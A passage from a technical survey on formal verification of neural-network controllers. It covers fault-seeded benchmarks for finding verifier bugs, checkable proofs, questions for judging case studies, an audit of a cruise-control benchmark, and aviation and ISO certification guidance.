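Zhou and colleagues built a test for such mistakes by training networks with known faults, so a verifier that reports "safe" despite a fault must have a bug. For each fault, they chose a point near an ordinary input and trained the network to give a wrong answer there, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else nearby. This was meant to keep a quick search from finding the fault, so that the verifier would have to start its actual analysis. They kept only the faults that a stronger attack also missed.

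The resulting collection has 26 networks and 206 hidden faults. It exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a verifier can handle all 206 cases correctly and still have a bug that only other networks trigger.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of this test. According to its public description, every instance has a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary instances so that developers could not know in advance that an instance had one. A developer who knows this could keep the tool from returning "safe" on these networks, so the competition version is useful mainly for honest debugging.

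### Proofs that a separate program can check

The most direct remedy would be to prove that the verifier itself has no bugs, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this close to infeasible because a mature verifier is large, complex software that runs on several platforms. The alternative is to have the verifier output its proof, which a much smaller program can then check.

Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network. A "safe" result needs more evidence because it covers infinitely many inputs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this evidence for a verifier that splits a problem into cases. The evidence is a tree of the same cases, with a list of numbers for each final case that shows the case is impossible.

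A network with one neuron is enough to show the idea. Let y = max(0, x − 1), with x at most 2, and suppose that y must stay below 1.5. The verifier looks for a violation and splits the problem in two. If the neuron is inactive, y is 0, so there is no violation. If it is active, y equals x − 1, and a violation would have to satisfy all of these inequalities:

- x ≤ 2
- y − x ≤ −1
- −y ≤ −1.5

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no violation exists. The proof records the split into cases and the multiplier for each inequality, here 1, 1 and 1. A checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

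Marabou can produce such proofs for ReLU and similar networks. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could itself make rounding errors. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language in which they could both run the program and prove it correct. This checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

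Work in 2025 aimed to make these proofs more practical. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* tries to make them smaller. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* replaces the network with a simpler one that over-approximates it. Any verifier can search for a simplified network that is safe, and the method produces a proof only after the verifier finds one. One part of the proof shows that the simplified network is safe, and the other shows that it over-approximates the original.

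These proofs cover only the network and assume exact arithmetic. A closed-loop result also depends on the software that computes bounds on the plant's motion, and such a checker does not examine that software. The checker would also accept a correct proof that the network with the hidden term of 100 is safe, because that network is safe in exact arithmetic.

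## Judging a verification case study

A correct proof, even one checked by an independent program, may still concern an easy requirement, a tiny set of starting states or a plant unlike any real one. A reader can find most of these weaknesses by asking eight questions, which the published study and its files are usually enough to answer without running a verifier.

### Eight questions for a sceptical reader

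**Does the property express the hazard?** A tool proves only the formula it is given, which may not match the claim in the study's title. One way to check the formula is to describe a disastrous run and see whether the formula forbids it. If the formula only restricts the network's output, proving it is weak evidence of safety unless someone has argued that the restriction keeps the machine safe. The ten ACAS Xu properties of 2017 restrict only the network's output and lack such an argument.

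**What share of the operating range does the proof cover?** A proof covers only the starting states it assumes, so the system may still fail from others. The share covered shrinks quickly as the number of variables grows. A proof that covers half the range of each of six variables covers 1/64 of the combinations, or about 1.6%. A study that gives its starting ranges but not the ranges in which the machine has to work warrants caution, because readers can't calculate this share.

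**What does the proof assume about the plant, sensors, delays and other agents?** An assumption is easier to judge if it comes with a number, such as the largest sensor error for which the proof still holds. Assumptions about other drivers and pilots deserve special attention, because studies often assume they hold a steady course. It is a bad sign if researchers measured an error but left it out of the requirement, as they did with the underwater vehicle's 0.6-metre position error.

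**The verified network should be the one that runs on the machine.** Engineers convert, compress and rescale networks between training and use, and researchers sometimes retrain or shrink a network so that a tool can handle it. A study is weak if its proof covers one network but its driving results come from another. A good study identifies the exact file it verified and analyses the preprocessing too.

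**How many cases stayed unresolved?** Suppose a tool attempts 100 cases, finishes 60 and proves 57. A study could report that it proved 95% of finished cases or 57% of all cases, but only the second figure describes the system, because it includes the 40 unresolved cases. It also matters where the unresolved cases occur. In the ACAS Xu study with restricted encounters, most of them involved an intruder approaching from the front left or front right.

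**Did anyone replay the counterexamples?** A reported failure may come from over-approximation, rounding or a conversion mistake. Replaying the counterexample with the controller's own code shows whether the controller gives those commands. A study's claim that a system is unsafe is weak if it gives no starting state that a reader could simulate. Researchers should also check whether any command could have prevented the failure.

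**Is there a baseline?** Running random simulations shows whether ordinary testing would have found the same faults. Trying a conventional controller, or one that does nothing, shows whether the requirement is hard to meet. In the emergency braking benchmark, 58% of the verified cells were safe even with the brakes off. A study that only compares the running times of verification tools has no baseline of this kind.

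**Can others rerun it?** To rerun a case study, other people need the network, the plant model, the requirement, the tool's settings and a script that runs them together. Only these files show what the tool analysed. Printed descriptions contain mistakes, such as the VerticalCAS climb rates in the wrong unit, and without the files nobody can tell a misprint from an error in the proof.

### Auditing the cruise-control benchmark

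The yearly competition's adaptive cruise control benchmark looks like one of the field's clearest successes. All four tools in the 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues verified it, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and it returns an acceleration command c. Both cars follow the same equations:

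- dv/dt = a
- da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The actual acceleration a therefore approaches the command with a lag of about half a second, and the last term is air drag. The car ahead suddenly brakes with c = −2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the following car must satisfy

gap ≥ 10 + 1.4v

where v is its own speed. This is stricter than merely avoiding a crash.

The cars start much farther apart than required. The car ahead starts between 90 and 110 metres and the following car between 10 and 11, so the gap is at least 90 − 11 = 79 metres. The following car starts at no more than 30.2 metres per second, which requires a gap of 10 + 1.4 · 30.2 = 52.3 metres, so the margin is at least 26.7 metres. The car ahead also starts at least 1.8 metres per second faster, so the gap grows for the first second or so.

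The test ends long before the car ahead stops. The lag costs about half a second of braking and drag removes another 0.2 metres per second, so from 32 metres per second its final speed is about

32 − 2 · (5 − 0.5) − 0.2 = 22.8 metres per second

From the fastest permitted start it is 23.0.

The requirement is easy to meet, as a baseline shows. The next table gives results from the benchmark's equations for the least favourable starting point, with two simple controllers in place of the network.

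| Following car | Gap after 5 seconds | Required gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 30.2 m/s | 67 m | 52 m | Passes |
| Constant command to accelerate at 0.8 m/s² | 59 m | 57 m | Passes |

An ordinary cruise control with no distance sensor would pass, and so would a car that accelerates to 120 kilometres an hour while the car ahead is braking. If the car with ordinary cruise control continued at 30.2 metres per second, it would break the distance rule after about 6.6 seconds and hit the car ahead after about 10.3 seconds, at a relative speed of 18 metres per second.

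The network may well brake correctly, but a controller that ignores the car ahead would also pass the test. A car that never brakes would fail if the test ran for seven seconds instead of five, or if the car ahead braked harder. With a command of −8 for the car ahead, the gap would shrink to about 36 metres after four seconds if the following car didn't brake. A controller that immediately braked equally hard would still pass. A test that lasted until the car ahead had stopped, after about 16 seconds, would need an extra rule, because the benchmark's equations would then make that car reverse.

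The proof does not cover:

- the last 11 seconds or so of the other car's braking
- harder braking, or a car that cuts in from another lane
- smaller gaps and other speeds
- errors in the measured distance or speed
- computing time, or a slower response from the brakes
- hills, wet roads and the limits of the tyres

The third item rules out nearly all combinations of the cars' speeds and the gap between them. If both cars can travel at 20 to 40 metres per second, with gaps of up to 150 metres, the starting set covers about one in 70,000 of the combinations, because each car's speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second.

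The benchmark does better on the remaining questions. It has no unresolved cases and no counterexamples to replay. The networks, plant models and code are public, and each team packages its tool so that the organisers' server can run it. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach reached the same verdict by different methods, so the verdict is unlikely to be the result of a programming mistake. The fourth tool, immrax, analysed a car whose command changes continuously, so its result concerns a slightly different loop. As far as the published description shows, no vehicle uses the network. The result is reliable, but it provides very little information about whether the controller is safe.

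### What assessors ask for

Regulators and standards committees ask some of the same questions. When their documents mention formal proof, they generally recommend it or treat it as one possible form of evidence.

| Document | Field | Status in December 2026 | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Aviation | Guidance since March 2024, successor proposed | Promising for robustness, mostly in small regions |
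| ForMuLA | Aviation | Research report from April 2023 | Evidence for stability, robustness and intended behaviour |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | No specific role in published accounts of the draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in 2024 | Recommended for high-risk systems |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Neural networks in general | Published in parts, the second in 2023 | Recommended, with a method for robustness |
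| IEC 61511 | Process industry | In use | No provision for neural networks |

The most detailed guidance comes from EASA, the European aviation regulator. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained network remains stable throughout its operational design domain, the full set of conditions it is meant to work in. This corresponds to the question about the share of the operating range. They must also verify robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. EASA expects formal methods to be useful for this, but says that in current research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations".

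That is a fair description of most work on image networks, but it is too pessimistic for small controllers with few inputs. The HorizontalCAS proof covered every position and heading, although only at fixed speeds. EASA also suggests using optimisation-based tools to search for inputs that mislead the network, then retraining it with those inputs. A tool used this way finds faults and doesn't have to prove that there are none.

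Because the deployed network can differ from the verified one, the concept paper requires applicants to state how far the deployed version's outputs may differ from the trained version's, and to check the effect of every conversion. A proof can allow for this difference by leaving a margin, as it can for rounding errors. But the tolerance has to hold for every input in the range, and comparing the two versions on a sample of inputs can't establish that.

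EASA has separate objectives for surrogate models, which replace slower, more detailed simulations in design work. Applicants need to document how accurate the original simulation is and account for the uncertainty that the replacement adds. EASA did not write these objectives for the generative networks that replace cameras in verification. They would be hard to meet for the taxiing and braking proofs, because nobody has a formal bound on the difference between the generated images and a real camera's.

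Applicants also have to bound how much worse a network might perform in service than in development. One classical bound, for n training examples, is

performance gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a type of model can fit. With d = 1,000, keeping the gap below one percentage point takes about 124 million examples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and for now lets applicants use a large separate test set instead. A proof over the whole input range avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on samples, but someone must first write the correct behaviour as a formula.

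The guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) took comments until August on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. Reinforcement learning produced many of the controllers in the case studies, including the racing car's. A separate EASA proposal from November 2025, made in response to the EU's AI Act, would turn the principles of trustworthy AI into detailed specifications. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA (2026) did not mention one when it listed its recent work for a conference that September.

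The same conference paper suggests that aviation authorities could ask applicants what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how operators will detect declining performance after deployment. The last question rarely applies to verification case studies, because their networks rarely enter service.

ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace, is the most direct official study of formal methods for neural networks. According to EASA, it showed that these methods can support several certification objectives, including stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The project studied a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing for maintenance on the ground. This network does not control anything, so the project did not have to verify a closed loop. Collins also had an interest in a favourable result, since the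 project goals on its slides (Collins Aerospace, 2023) include positioning the company as a technology leader. A later EASA research project, MLEAP, took up ForMuLA's results and chose ACAS Xu as one of its test cases.

The planned international standard for machine learning in aircraft is called ED-324 by the European body EUROCAE and ARP6983 by its American counterpart, SAE. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with an analysis of what it lacks for reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

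The first edition will not cover the most critical functions. Aviation grades functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the committee agreed on guidance only for levels C and D. EASA also plans not to accept machine learning at levels A and B for now. Controllers that keep aircraft from colliding would probably need one of those two levels, so the first rules will not cover the applications for which a proof would be most valuable.

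The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a different concern. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. One is sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A robustness proof can bound this directly. Most of the others measure error, confidence and data coverage, for which statistics are more natural evidence than proofs.

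The FAA and Collins have agreed on how to show that one neural network, which advises pilots on cruising altitude, complies with FAA rules. The network is a level D function, and pilots can ignore its advice. Collins began the process with a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't mention a formal proof.

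Outside aviation, Fink and colleagues found that ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 all recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish before there is agreement on a full standard. The second part of ISO/IEC 24029 describes how to use formal methods to assess robustness, so complying with it would not show that the property expresses the hazard.

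IEC 61511 gives plant owners the least guidance, since as of 2025 it made no provision for neural networks in protection systems. A plant can still use a network for ordinary control if a conventional system provides the protection. The plant's safety would then not depend on the network, so a proof about the network would mainly help avoid unnecessary shutdowns.

### Do proofs about simplified models mislead?

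Some engineers doubt that proofs like these are worth having. Their best evidence is the racing car, because one of its verified networks crashed in all ten runs in an unmodified hallway. The simplifications that make a proof possible often remove whatever causes trouble on the real machine, such as reflections, delays or unusual light. The cruise-control benchmark is another reason for doubt, because its proof shows almost nothing about the controller even if the model is perfect.

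Supporters of formal verification answer that it finds faults that testing misses. The ACAS Xu prototype is their best evidence, because a systematic search found near collisions of a kind that 1.5 million random simulations usually missed. Checking that tests have exercised every part of a program, one of the main safeguards in ordinary software testing, also doesn't work for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a network.

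The doubts are about "verified" verdicts, whereas the successes are mostly "falsified" ones. A counterexample is a concrete run, so engineers can replay it in a better simulator or on the machine, and if it turns out to be false, they have lost some time. They can't replay a proof, and relying on one that rests on a bad model could lead to an accident. Counterexamples also depend on the model. For the single pendulum, a different assumption about timing reversed the verdict.

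Simulation doesn't resolve the first objection, because random tests of the same model share its errors. The racing car's problem appeared only in runs in the real hallway, and ten or twenty such runs are too few to reveal rare failures.

The claim that verification finds faults therefore has good support. There is much less evidence that a "verified" verdict predicts how a physical machine will behave. The racing-car trials tested this directly but gave it only weak support.

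A proof is more useful if the machine can detect when its assumptions no longer hold. EASA's guidance already includes monitoring whether a system is still within its intended operating conditions. For the racing car, the monitor could compare each lidar reading with the distance expected from the car's estimated position. If several rays showed open space where there should be a wall, the car could slow down or stop, because the proof would no longer apply.
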